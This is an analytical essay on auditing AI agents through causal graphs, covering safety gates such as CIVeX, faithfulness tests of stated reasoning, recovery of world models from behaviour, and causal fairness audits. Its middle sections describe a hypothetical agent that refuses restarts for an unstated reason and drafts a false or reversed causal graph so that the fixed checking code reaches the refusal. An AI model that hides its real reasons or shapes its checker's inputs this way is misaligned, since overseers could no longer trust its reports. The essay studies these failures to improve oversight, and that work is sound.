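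Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the idea to other kinds of harm that a user can measure. They call such methods Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The requirement is

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, a(D) is what the algorithm returns, and g is positive when the result is unacceptable. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a standard algorithm often proposed insulin policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

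*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to three small language models. If a newly trained model fails a safety test on held-out data, the program returns "no solution found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model.

These methods count "no solution found" as safe, and CIVeX's guarantee also counts every refusal as safe. This makes sense if a tolerable treatment or model stays in use, but when a web service is failing, doing nothing may be the most harmful choice.

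### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee requires a correct graph, positivity, no interference between cases, and a valid estimator and confidence bound. Under these assumptions, Rovai proves that

P(executed and harmful) ≤ α

With α = 5%, on average at most 50 of every 1,000 proposed actions will be both executed and harmful. The share of executed actions that are harmful can be higher than 5%. If CIVeX executes 100 of the 1,000, half of those could be harmful. Rovai describes the bound as joint in the main text but as a "per-execute" probability in the abstract.

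For example, suppose 950 of the 1,000 proposals are very slightly harmful and 50 are clearly beneficial. Each slightly harmful action has nearly a 5% chance of passing by luck, so about 47 pass, along with the 50 beneficial ones. Almost half of the executed actions are harmful, though only slightly. Actions that do more harm are much less likely to pass. An action whose true effect is two standard errors below zero has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of passing.

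*NL2RCtrl* (2026) describes a system that turns written requirements into control programs, and notes the same limit on the system's guarantee. It also reports how often the system issues a program, because a system that never issued one would still meet the guarantee.

Limiting harm among executed actions takes a different kind of evidence. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, use past actions labelled with the harm they caused, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their gate may execute actions without further checks if

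average observed harm + √(ln(K/δ) / 2n) ≤ ε

where n is the number of labelled actions that the gate would have executed this way, K is the number of thresholds tried, δ is the accepted chance of error and ε is the limit on average harm. In their simulation, 40,000 records were enough to certify a limit of 0.014 but not a lower one, although the true figure was about 0.0035.

Labels are harder to get for a causal gate, because a log of executed restarts doesn't show which ones did harm. An experiment could estimate the average effect for a group of similar incidents.

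The 5% also applies to each proposal separately, so an agent could search through actions just as it could search through analyses. If it made 20 independent proposals, each slightly harmful, the chance that at least one passed would be about 64%. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar bias: choosing the boldest policy that still looks safe favours policies whose risk the data understate. Its method starts from a policy known to be safe and moves away from it only while every policy along the way stays within the risk limit.

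A final gap is that CIVeX considers reversibility only when deciding whether to experiment. Once the graph identifies an effect, permanently deleting data has to meet the same standard as restarting a service, even though an action that helps on average can do serious damage in a particular case. In CASEL's simulation, the gate can try reversible changes in a sandbox and send serious irreversible ones to a person. With these options, 7.0% of runs included a seriously harmful action, compared with 15.5% when the gate used the same amount of computation but could only run an extra verification. Zhang and colleagues assumed how effective each check would be, so the simulation supports taking reversibility into account but does not predict results in practice.

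### Results on simulated tasks

Rovai tested CIVeX on 1,890 simulated cases from six families of tasks, including database indexes, service restarts and log retention. The proposed action is harmful in about half of the cases, and harmful actions cannot be identified by name. Any hidden confounding is moderate in 1,050 cases. In the other 840, it is strong enough to make harmful actions look beneficial and vice versa.

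A method gains points equal to the size of an action's effect when it executes a beneficial action or refuses a harmful one. It loses the same number of points when it executes a harmful action, and 30% of that number when it refuses a beneficial one. It also loses 0.05 points for each execution. The table gives average scores, with the share of all cases in which the method executed a harmful action in brackets.

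| Method | Moderate confounding | Strong confounding |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle that knows the true effect | +2.90 (0%) | +2.76 (0%) |
| Simple policy gate | +2.90 (0%) | −0.27 (28.3%) |
| CIVeX | +2.29 (0%) | +2.23 (0%) |
| CIVeX without experiments | +2.04 (0%) | +0.99 (0%) |
| Always abstain | +1.43 (0%) | +0.99 (0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning step by step | +2.28 (0.2%) | +1.65 (0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning step by step | +2.08 (2.3%) | +1.82 (1.0%) |
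| Claude Opus 4.7, one-word verdict | +1.87 (5.7%) | +1.57 (10.2%) |

The simple policy gate approves an action when the raw comparison in the log favours it. Under moderate confounding, that comparison always correctly showed whether an action was beneficial, so the gate made no mistakes, while CIVeX failed to execute about 40% of the beneficial actions. Under strong confounding, the gate did worse than refusing every action, as one would expect, because those cases were designed to make the raw comparison misleading.

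Rovai also varied the strength of the confounder. The simple gate beat CIVeX at strengths up to 1.5 but fell behind at 2.0. The main test of strong confounding used 2.5. Simulations can't show how strong confounding is in real operations logs. A team whose logs are only mildly confounded could lose more from CIVeX's refusals than it gains in safety.

Under strong confounding, CIVeX's entire advantage over always abstaining came from experiments, which were ideal in the simulation. When CIVeX requested an experiment and one was available, the simulator supplied data with randomly assigned actions and removed the hidden confounder from the graph. The scoring counted only the final decision, so running an experiment carried no penalty.

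None of the 1,890 cases had a harmful execution, which suggests a true rate below 0.16% if the cases are independent. But Rovai generated them in seven batches and recommends more cautiously treating each batch as one observation, which gives an upper limit of 43% for the share of batches with a harmful execution.

The language models received the same graph and a summary of the data. In the step-by-step version, the prompt included a rule to execute an action only if the lower bound was not negative. Opus nearly matched CIVeX under moderate confounding, but under strong confounding it often abstained in cases where CIVeX ran an experiment and reached the right answer. Sonnet approved some harmful actions in both settings. Newer models may do better, but comparing a number with zero takes one line of code, so there is little reason to use a language model for it.

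### Tests on data from outside the benchmark

Rovai also used a standard dataset that combines the characteristics of real infants from a US trial with simulated outcomes. The treatment was harmful in 487 of its 7,470 cases, and CIVeX approved it in 10 of those, or 0.13% of all cases. Treating everyone would have caused harm in 6.5%. The graph came from established practice with this dataset, so the test does not show what happens when an important cause is missing.

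A test on logs from the Japanese fashion retailer ZOZO supports CIVeX less than its lack of wrong approvals suggests. CIVeX used logs from the shop's recommendation system to judge which of 48 items had above-average click rates, and separate logs with randomly chosen recommendations provided the correct answers. A naive rule approved 16 items, 8 of them wrongly, and judged 27 of the 48 correctly. CIVeX approved none wrongly but also judged 27 correctly, so it was no more accurate overall.

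These figures imply that CIVeX approved nothing. The naive rule's 27 correct answers were 8 approvals and 19 refusals. It also wrongly approved 8 items, so a correct gate would refuse 27 items (19 plus 8). CIVeX made no wrong approvals, so it refused all 27, and those refusals account for its whole score. Always abstaining would have produced the same result, although Rovai presents it as confirmation that the benchmark's record carries over to real production logs.

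In a third test, CIVeX estimated that a job-training programme raised earnings by $1,676, close to the experimental result of $1,794. The data came from the randomised trial itself, so there was little confounding to remove.

### A declared gap and an undeclared one

Rovai tested errors in the graph by replacing measured confounders with a two-headed arrow between action and outcome. Even with every measured confounder replaced, CIVeX still approved no harmful actions, but its correct executions fell from 32.4% of cases to 17.9%. However, the two-headed arrow marks a missing cause, which CIVeX is built to respond to. A wrong graph would leave out both the confounder and the arrow.

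If the graph for the restart log without its severity column omitted the two-headed arrow, the lower bound would be +13.2 points and CIVeX would execute the restart. The certificate would contain a valid hash, a correct calculation and an identification argument that follows from the graph. Rovai later found in *Who Verifies the Graph?* (2026) that CIVeX's safety record does not hold when the graph is wrong.

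### Keeping the graph correct

Rovai outlines how an organisation could maintain its graphs. Experts would draft a graph, using results from earlier trials where these exist. They would check it against held-out experimental data, or use sensitivity analysis to see how much a missing cause could matter. A registry would store each approved version with a signature and a date. Software would monitor the variables used for adjustment and trigger a new review if they changed.

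Versioning also helps after a mistake. If each certificate names the version of the graph behind it, an engineer who discovers that severity is missing can find every action approved using the faulty version. The signature protects against someone altering the graph to get an action approved.

Reviewing every proposed change would take a lot of expert time, and many changes make no difference to the decision. *AgentCBO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to propose changes to a graph while it guides a series of experiments. Fixed code compares each proposal with the last committed graph, using confidence scores and quick checks of whether the change could affect which experiments to consider. Similar code could send an expert only the changes that alter the restart's adjustment set. The expert would still have to judge whether the new arrow is correct.

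A graph can be wrong from the start, and monitoring the inputs won't reveal the error if nothing changes. The system described in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) therefore also compares the predicted result of each action with the actual result. If an agent used the faulty restart graph and restarted the service in every incident, the predicted recovery rate would be 76%, but the actual rate would be only 62.5%. After 100 restarts, there would typically be about 38 failures instead of the predicted 24, a gap large enough to trigger a review in most cases. An engineer would still have to work out whether the graph was wrong or the incidents had become harder to resolve.

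This kind of monitoring works only for actions that the gate allows. If a faulty graph made a useful restart look harmful, the agent would never restart the service, so no failed prediction would reveal the error. Periodic experiments can reveal both wrongly allowed and wrongly refused actions. For example, the agent could toss a coin to decide whether to restart in one of every 20 incidents, and follow the gate in the rest. If restarts lower the recovery rate by 7.5 percentage points and the gate correctly refuses them, this would lose about 2 recoveries per 1,000 incidents. But collecting even 100 randomised incidents would take 2,000 incidents, and by then the service may have changed.

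### What experiments and refusals cost

Experiments look much less attractive when the losses from running them are counted. In Rovai's cases with strong confounding, executing every action scored about 1 point less on average than abstaining, so an experiment that took the action just twice would typically lose about 2 points. The experiments raised CIVeX's average score by 1.24 points, which is less than that loss. To be worthwhile, an experiment's result has to apply to many later decisions.

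Measuring the restart's effect takes an experiment with 1,240 incidents. If restarting lowers the recovery rate by 7.5 points, the experiment would result in about 47 fewer recoveries than leaving the service alone. If restarting raises the rate by 7.5 points, refusing to restart would result in 93 fewer recoveries than restarting every time over the same number of incidents, and the losses would continue afterwards. If the gate recorded only harmful executions, its safety record would not include these losses.

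A smaller experiment is easier to run but may not change the decision. With 100 incidents, the estimated benefit must be at least 15.5 points for the lower bound to reach zero. If the true benefit were 7.5 points, the restart would meet that threshold in only about one in five such experiments.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, work out when a check is worth making. In their example, an agent must decide whether to confirm a stored address before shipping a parcel. Suppose the address has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check gives the right answer 90% of the time, and not sending the parcel counts as a loss of 1 unit.

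- If a lost parcel costs less than 2 units, the agent should send it without checking. Even after a check that says the address is wrong, there is a 50% chance that it is right, so sending the parcel is still cheaper than keeping it.
- If a lost parcel costs more than 82 units, the agent should decline without checking. Even a check that confirms the address leaves a 1.2% chance of error, which is too high at that price.
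- Between these limits, a check can change the decision, so it may be worthwhile if it is cheap enough.

CIVeX makes no such calculation before calling for an experiment. It considers whether the action is affordable and reversible, but not how likely the experiment is to change the verdict or how often the agent will face the same decision again. An operations team could make that calculation once for each type of action. A long experiment could be worthwhile for restarts, which come up in every incident. For a database migration that the company will run only once, the team would probably have to rely on an engineer's judgement.

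## Whether the written graph describes how the system decided

Independence tests, experiments and an engineer's review can help establish whether a graph describes a service accurately. They don't show whether the agent used that graph to decide, because an agent can submit an accurate graph and choose its action for other reasons.

Suppose an operations agent declines a restart and submits the confounder graph, which implies that restarting would lose 7.5 points. Both the graph and the decision are correct. But the agent would have declined anyway, because its instructions mention that the head of operations dislikes restarts. This makes no difference until the agent moves to a service where the mediator graph is true and restarting would gain 18 points. There it will probably still decline, and it may well write a graph that justifies that decision.

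An auditor who redoes the calculation can catch a decision that conflicts with the graph, but a decision can easily agree with the graph even if the system did not use it.

### Correct predictions from incomplete graphs

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents' written graphs match their answers. Each test simulates a laboratory containing crystals with properties such as temperature and radiation. A hidden structural causal model determines how these properties affect one another and a crystal's resonance frequency. The agent receives some earlier measurements and can adjust one property at a time on a test crystal. It must then predict the frequency of another crystal that follows the same equations and whose other properties it can see. Each test uses a new causal model, so an agent can't just repeat causal facts from its training text (the "causal parrots"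 objection).

At every step, the agent also writes down its current estimate of the arrows and an equation for the frequency. A program compares these with the hidden model. The table gives results for GPT-5.2-high, an OpenAI model, on systems with six variables. Scores for arrows and equations run from 0 to 1.

| Evidence available | Correct predictions | Written arrows that were right | True arrows written down | Overall graph score (F1) | Score for the frequency equation |
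|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 observations | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 5 observations and 20 interventions | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 20 interventions | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

Yang and colleagues present the gap between 92% and 0.47 as evidence that an agent can predict well without recovering the mechanism. But with observations only, every arrow the agent wrote was right, and so was its equation for the frequency. The missing arrows were those between the other properties, and the agent didn't need them because it could read the second crystal's properties and put them into the equation. The graph was enough to justify the prediction, but predicting the effect of raising the temperature would have required the missing arrows too.

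The results with interventions only are more worrying. On systems with four variables, GPT-5.2-high predicted correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, while its written equations scored between 0.26 and 0.35. Equations that poor could not have produced those predictions, so the agent must often have worked from something it didn't write down. The same averages would result if about a third of the runs ended with a correct equation and the rest with none that the program could read. In either case, an auditor could not have traced most of the correct answers to the written model.

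A graph can also have the right arrows and still lead to wrong predictions, so a reviewer who checks only the arrows can miss most of the problem. When Yang and colleagues replaced linear equations with quadratic ones, the smaller GPT-5-mini's accuracy on four variables fell from 48% to 24%. Its graph score fell only from 0.79 to 0.74, but the score for its frequency equation fell from 0.59 to 0.25.

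Many runs failed because the agent stopped too early. Both successful and failed runs left about half of the permitted interventions unused, and the failed runs often ended with a model that contradicted the agent's own data. Adding one step for the agent to check its model against that data raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on four variables from 48% to 60%. The gain was six more correct answers out of 50, and some of it could be luck. In an audited system, ordinary code could run this check by substituting the recorded data into the recorded equation.

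The systems in these tests had three to seven variables and mostly linear equations, and each model attempted each system once. With a mixture of observations and interventions, GPT-5.2-high's accuracy fell from 100% on three variables to 64% on seven. Newer models would probably do better, but real services have far more variables.

The instructions required agents to derive the equation through causal reasoning rather than by fitting a curve to the data. With 20 observations and no interventions, curve fitting is the obvious way to find the equation. A correct equation looks the same whichever method produced it, so the written record isn't enough to tell whether an agent followed this instruction.

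### Changing a stated step

An auditor can test whether a stated reason affects a decision by intervening on the reasoning itself. This means changing one step, letting the agent continue from there and seeing whether the answer changes. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, treats the steps and the answer as variables in a structural causal model. A second language model rewrites a step to contradict the original, and the agent then regenerates everything that follows. If a is the original answer, a* is the new one and S is their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

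φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

A score near zero means the answer hardly changed. Khanzadeh counts this as a violation if the rewritten step differed enough that the answer should have changed.

The experiment used an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and always reversed the agent's first reasoning step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how similar the answers were.

| Type of question | Average φ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
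| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the new first step was a denial that humans cause global warming, yet the agent's final answer barely changed. Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions the agent takes its answer from memory, and the written reasoning mostly doesn't determine it.

The exact percentages are doubtful. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but reports auditing 30 reasoning traces, with violations in 77% of them. The three percentages in the table can't all come from 30 traces, because getting 92%, 96% and 20% would take at least 12, 23 and 5 traces respectively, or 40 in total. Only the broad contrast between mathematics and the other subjects seems safe to use.

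An unchanged answer shows that the agent could reach it without the original step. The agent may still be using its reasoning, though, because it regenerates the later steps and can correct the planted error there. Khanzadeh found that it often did. An auditor therefore has to read the later steps. If the agent rejects the planted claim in them and reasons back to the original answer, the written reasoning may still be producing that answer. If the agent accepts the claim there but gives an answer that contradicts it, the answer came from something other than the written reasoning.

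A changed answer shows that the text has some influence, but not that the influence works the way the text describes. A contradictory step may just confuse the model. Some answers would also change if the agent ran again with no edit, so an auditor has to measure how often that happens. Khanzadeh reports no such measurement.

Graphs allow a sharper test than ordinary prose does because an auditor can calculate from them which edits should change the decision. Reversing the arrow between severity and restart changes the calculated effect from −7.5 points to +18, so it should turn a refusal into a restart. Describing the same arrow in different words should not change the decision. Suppose an auditor runs the agent 100 times with each version, and it restarts the service 4 times with the original graph, 6 times with the reworded one and 91 times with the reversed one. In that case, the graph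 determines most of the agent's decisions. If the last figure were 9, the agent would hardly be using the graph. Either result would apply only to incidents like the ones in the test.

### Making the model answer through its graph

Developers could also require the system to derive its answer from its graph. *Causal-Audit* does this part of the time. Its language model marks each link in the graph as an increase or a decrease and gives it a score between 0 and 1 for how well it survives a counterfactual question. The system multiplies the scores along each chain of links and discards chains whose total is below 0.6. It then works out each chain's direction by multiplying signs, so that two decreases make an increase. If W⁺ is the total weight of the chains that favour "more" and W⁻ the total for "less", its confidence is

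|W⁺ − W⁻| / (W⁺ + W⁻) × log(1 + number of chains)

When this figure is above a threshold, the system uses the formula's answer. Otherwise the language model reads the surviving chains and gives its own answer, which replaces the formula's if the two disagree. The graph therefore determines the final answer only when the evidence is fairly strong and one-sided. An overseer would need to know which method produced each decision.

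The paper also has an example in which false links lead to the right answer. A patient has noticed no fatigue or muscle aches, and the question is whether this makes Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, more or less likely. The correct answer is "less", and two of the three chains pointed that way. One of these includes the claims that having no symptoms worsens overall health and that better health makes Chagas more likely. The other includes the claim that a higher probability of infection makes Chagas less likely. All three claims are false, but the language model gave the retained links scores of about 0.9 to 1.0.

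The medical benchmark could not have penalised these mistakes. It treats a symptom as raising the chance of a disease if patients with the symptom have the disease more often, which is a correlation and not the effect of changing the symptom. Relieving a patient's fatigue would not remove the parasite. A correct causal graph would therefore show that changing the symptom has no effect on the disease, but the test accepted only "more" or "less" as answers. Mistral-7B, a small open model, improved from 43.5% to 74.5% on this benchmark when it used the method. Those figures are the best of several attempts, and they are little evidence of whether its graphs were right.

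### Recovering the graph from behaviour

Auditors can also ignore what a system writes and work backwards from what it does. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that this is possible in principle for an agent that copes well with change. Suppose someone tells the agent about each change σ to its environment, and its choices always earn nearly as much as the best possible ones:

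expected payoff under σ ≥ best possible expected payoff under σ − δ

If this holds for a large enough set of changes, the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its payoff. When δ is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ. If δ is zero, the choices determine the exact graph and probabilities. With a larger δ, the recovered graph may lack some weaker arrows.

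In a simple example of the method, an agent earns a point each night for correctly forecasting whether a service will fail. The service fails on 70% of nights with heavy traffic and 10% of nights with light traffic, probabilities taken from *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025). The auditor doesn't know these figures but can describe hypothetical nights and ask the agent for a forecast.

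1. The auditor tells the agent that, with probability q, someone will keep traffic heavy, and that otherwise someone will keep the service running whatever happens. The chance of failure is 0.7q, so a good agent forecasts failure once q is above 5/7, or about 71%.
2. The auditor raises q until the forecast changes. A failure is as likely as not at that point, so the failure rate with heavy traffic must be 0.5 ÷ 5/7 = 70%.
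3. For light traffic, the auditor replaces the guaranteed success with a guaranteed failure. The chance of failure is then 0.1q + (1 − q), and the forecast changes at q = 5/9, which gives a failure rate of 10%.
4. The two rates differ, so traffic affects failures. The arrow must run in that direction, because someone set the traffic from outside.

The theorem requires the agent to do well under every such change to every relevant variable, and under random mixtures of changes. The auditor must know the agent's goal, and the best choice must depend on the environment. The theorem covers "almost all" decision problems because a few finely tuned environments are exceptions. It also assumes that the agent's action affects the payoff only directly, not by changing the environment, which is true of a forecast but not of a restart.

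Richens and Everitt call the agent's choices "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone with the full list of choices could calculate the model. The agent does not need to store or consult a graph, since an enormous table giving the best choice for every situation would also satisfy the theorem.

An auditor could still compare the recovered graph with the written one. If the written graph has no arrow from traffic to failures but the agent's forecasts respond to traffic as they do in the example, the written graph does not describe how the agent makes its forecasts.

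In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment, such as robots in a factory. The algorithm in their shorter paper requires an agent that makes the best choice after every change. It must also be told which variables the action affects directly, and it does not work out the probabilities for those variables. If a restart acts directly on recovery, the algorithm therefore does not estimate the effect the gate needs. In *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, Ceriscioli (2026) sets out a plan to find when such algorithms can be used, and notes that researchers have done little to explore alternatives to learning graphs from data.

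A related theorem concerns agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that such an agent's choices determine the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. If that probability is P, the error in the recovered value is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the number of subgoals the agent can achieve in sequence and δ is now its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, a simplified version of the method recovered these probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result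 to environments that the agent can only partly see.

This recovered model predicts what happens next but can fail to determine the direction of arrows between variables that change at the same time. An agent can therefore pursue many goals with less causal knowledge than it needs to cope with many changes. Richens and colleagues also caution that the theorem shows only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. One variant seems better suited to auditing because it recovers the agent's own beliefs, including mistaken ones. It assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally according to those beliefs.

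All these methods require an auditor to observe the agent in many situations, because its ordinary behaviour may not be enough. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments. The first works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%, and the system knows this. Some patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit everything the auditor has seen so far:

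| | First treatment works | Second treatment works |
|---|---|---|
| Before the other drug, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the other drug, one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the other drug, the other model | 80% | 40% |

The system will choose the second treatment if it has learned the first model, and the first treatment if it has learned the second. More records from before the change would not help the auditor predict which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the system is told that something about a variable has changed, but not how, the auditor cannot rule out any decision from its past behaviour.

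### Letting fixed code decide

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by having fixed code make the decision from the committed graph, as in CIVeX. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a framework that could extend this approach to multi-step plans. Its planner calculates decisions from an explicit causal model and treats changes in the environment as interventions on that model. When it is unclear which change has occurred, the planner keeps a probability for each possibility.

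With fixed code, an auditor doesn't have to ask whether the graph influenced the decision, because the code has no access to the agent's other reasons. This works only if the code always determines the final decision, which it does not in *Causal-Audit*.

But those other reasons can still influence the graph. A language model that avoids restarts because the head of operations dislikes them can no longer decline one itself, but it can draft a graph that makes the code decline. In the service where restarts make incidents milder, the model only has to reverse the arrow between restart and severity, and the code will correctly apply its rule to the wrong number. The model need not do this deliberately, since the sentence about the head of operations could make the reversed arrow seem more plausible. The model could also avoid proposing restarts, so the code would have none to evaluate.

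An auditor can apply the same kind of intervention test to the drafting by having the model draft the graph many times with the sentence about the head of operations in its instructions and many times without it. That person's preferences have no bearing on how the service works, so the two sets of graphs should differ only by chance. Miao and colleagues made a similar comparison between agents with opposing beliefs about immigration.

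Committing the graph before anyone proposes an action also helps, because the model then has less information about which arrows would favour which decision. This offers little protection when the same model maintains the graph for a service it may have to restart every day, since it can easily predict how each arrow would affect the next decision.

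## Auditing decisions for forbidden causes and unwanted incentives

The head of operations' dislike of restarts should not influence whether an agent restarts a service. To look for forbidden causes like this, an auditor needs a graph that includes the decision, with arrows from whatever influences it. The arrows out of the decision show how a system could do better at its goal by changing something it should leave alone.

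### Counterfactual fairness

Most research on forbidden causes concerns software that scores people for jobs, loans or bail. In 2017, Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a test called counterfactual fairness: a person's score should be the same as it would have been if that person had belonged to another group. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, write this as

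P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a)

where a is the person's group, a′ is the other group, x is everything else on record about the person, and Ŷ(a′) is the score they would have received as a member of the other group.

Suppose a hiring system gives men 2 extra points. Men in this labour market also have 3 more years of experience because of their sex, and each year adds half a point. If A is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman,

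experience = 3 × A + other causes

score = 2 × A + 0.5 × experience + other causes

Suppose a man has 5 years of experience and a score of 4.5. According to the first equation, being a man accounts for 3 of those years. As a woman, he would have had 2 years of experience and a score of 1. The system fails the test because the scores differ by 3.5 points.

A developer could satisfy counterfactual fairness by scoring applicants only on things that their sex does not affect. In this example, that means subtracting 3 years from every man's experience, so a man with 5 years and a woman with 2 would get the same score. An employer might object that the man still has more experience, but counterfactual fairness does not allow the score to reflect that difference.

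### Separating legitimate paths from forbidden ones

Path-specific effects do make that allowance, because they measure the influence of a trait along some paths and ignore the others. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026), which applies the idea to credit decisions, defines the two parts as

direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

In the hiring case, Y(1, M(0)) is the score a man would get with the experience he would have had as a woman. For the applicant above, this score is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. The direct effect is 3 − 1 = 2 points, and the indirect effect is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 points.

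If the company considers experience a legitimate reason for a higher score, only the 2 points are discrimination. But men may have more experience because earlier employers refused to hire women, and the company might then want to count all 3.5. The formulas can't determine which figure to use. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) notes that path-specific fairness leaves institutions to decide which paths are admissible.

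An auditor who can submit applications to the system has an easier way to measure the direct effect. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit that neutralises the signals of a protected trait in an application and checks whether the decision changes. The audit needs no causal model of the applicants, but it can't detect discrimination that shortened their careers before they applied.

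### How a hidden cause distorts the audit

Often an auditor has only past records. Suppose some applicants have a contact in the industry, who helps them find work and also puts in a good word that raises their score. Men and women are equally likely to have a contact, and the records don't mention contacts at all. Because people with contacts have both more experience and higher scores, the analysis gives experience too much credit, say 0.9 points a year instead of 0.5. The total effect of sex still comes out correctly at 3.5 points, but the two parts do not:

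indirect effect = 3 × 0.9 = 2.7

direct effect = 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8

The audit missed 60% of the direct discrimination. If the hidden cause had raised the figure for experience to about 1.17, the audit would have found none.

This happens because experience is a collider. Among applicants with equal experience, more of the women have contacts, whose recommendations partly offset the points they lose for being women. The omitted-cause formula gives the size of the error. If a contact is worth 4 points, and the share of applicants with one is 30 percentage points higher among women than men, leaving contacts out hides 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 points of the penalty. *MediPFN* (2026) uses a similar product to limit the possible error in an indirect effect. In its simulation, the hidden cause changes the outcome by at most 1.563 and differs in frequency by at most 0.213, so the error is at most 0.33. A real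 auditor would have to guess the first two numbers.

Kilbertus and colleagues ask how unfair a supposedly fair predictor could become. In their main example, the predictor estimates law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores, after removing the estimated influence of race. If a hidden cause affects both earlier grades and test scores, the predictor removes the wrong amount of that influence. The researchers limit how strongly the unexplained parts of the two could be correlated, then calculate how much the predictions would change if a student's race were different.

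Unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero and then more slowly until it was very high. The predictor still looked fairer at every level than ordinary predictors trained with or without race, but its unfairness was measured differently from theirs. Kilbertus and colleagues measured an ordinary predictor's unfairness by how far its output was from the fair predictor's, so any difference counted as unfairness, even one that made the prediction more accurate.

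Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, calculate upper and lower limits on each path's effect for a given strength of hidden confounding, and train a predictor to keep even the worst-case effect small. On simulated data, the direct effect averaged between 0.05 and 0.06 over five runs for a predictor trained with ordinary fairness constraints, and between 0.00 and 0.01 for theirs. The ordinary predictor's results varied by about 0.05 from run to run, so the improvement is less certain than it looks. On data from a survey of US prisoners, their predictor predicted similar sentences for white and non-white drug offenders, while an ordinary one predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, but the correct predictions are unknown.

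Each of these methods covers only some hidden causes. Schröder and colleagues consider causes that the protected trait shares with another variable, and Kilbertus and colleagues consider causes that two features share. Neither method covers causes like the industry contact, which affects a feature and the outcome. *MediPFN* covers causes of that kind but leaves for future work those that the protected trait shares with other variables. An auditor who runs one of these analyses and finds little sensitivity could still be missing an important hidden cause of a kind that the analysis doesn't cover.

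### When the graph decides the verdict

Drawing the wrong arrows in a causal graph can do more damage to an audit than misjudging the arrows' strengths. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) audits COMPAS, software that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. African-American defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. The researchers divide such gaps into direct effects, indirect effects and "spurious" effects, which come from common causes of race and the score, such as where a person lives.

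They used an algorithm to infer the graph from the data, and ruled out some arrows themselves. The resulting graph had no directed path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects were zero by construction. The whole gap was spurious, and COMPAS passed the counterfactual fairness test for race. Rho and colleagues argue that a spurious effect of this size should still count as unfair.

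The zeros also depend on the COMPAS graph having no arrow from race to prior criminal record. The diagram that introduces the method includes this arrow, because a biased judge may treat the same act more strictly depending on the defendant's race. If the COMPAS graph included it too, some of the 25 points could be an indirect effect, and the software could fail the test it passed.

Auditors can compare error rates between groups without a causal graph, but those comparisons also have weaknesses. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) looked for three problems in 14 standard datasets: a doubtful measure of the outcome, missing cases, and other policies of the organisation that affect the outcome. Every dataset had at least one, and about 60% had all three. Realistic amounts of such bias could make many common fairness measures uninformative. The simplest measure,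 which only compares how often each group gets a favourable prediction, was the most robust.

### Whether race or sex can be a variable

All the causal calculations above treat sex or race as something one can change while leaving the rest of the graph alone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this misunderstands what such categories are. They discuss a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, yet within departments women did about as well as men or slightly better. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. In Pearl's graph of the case, sex affects admission directly and through the choice of department, and the direct effect represents intentional discrimination.

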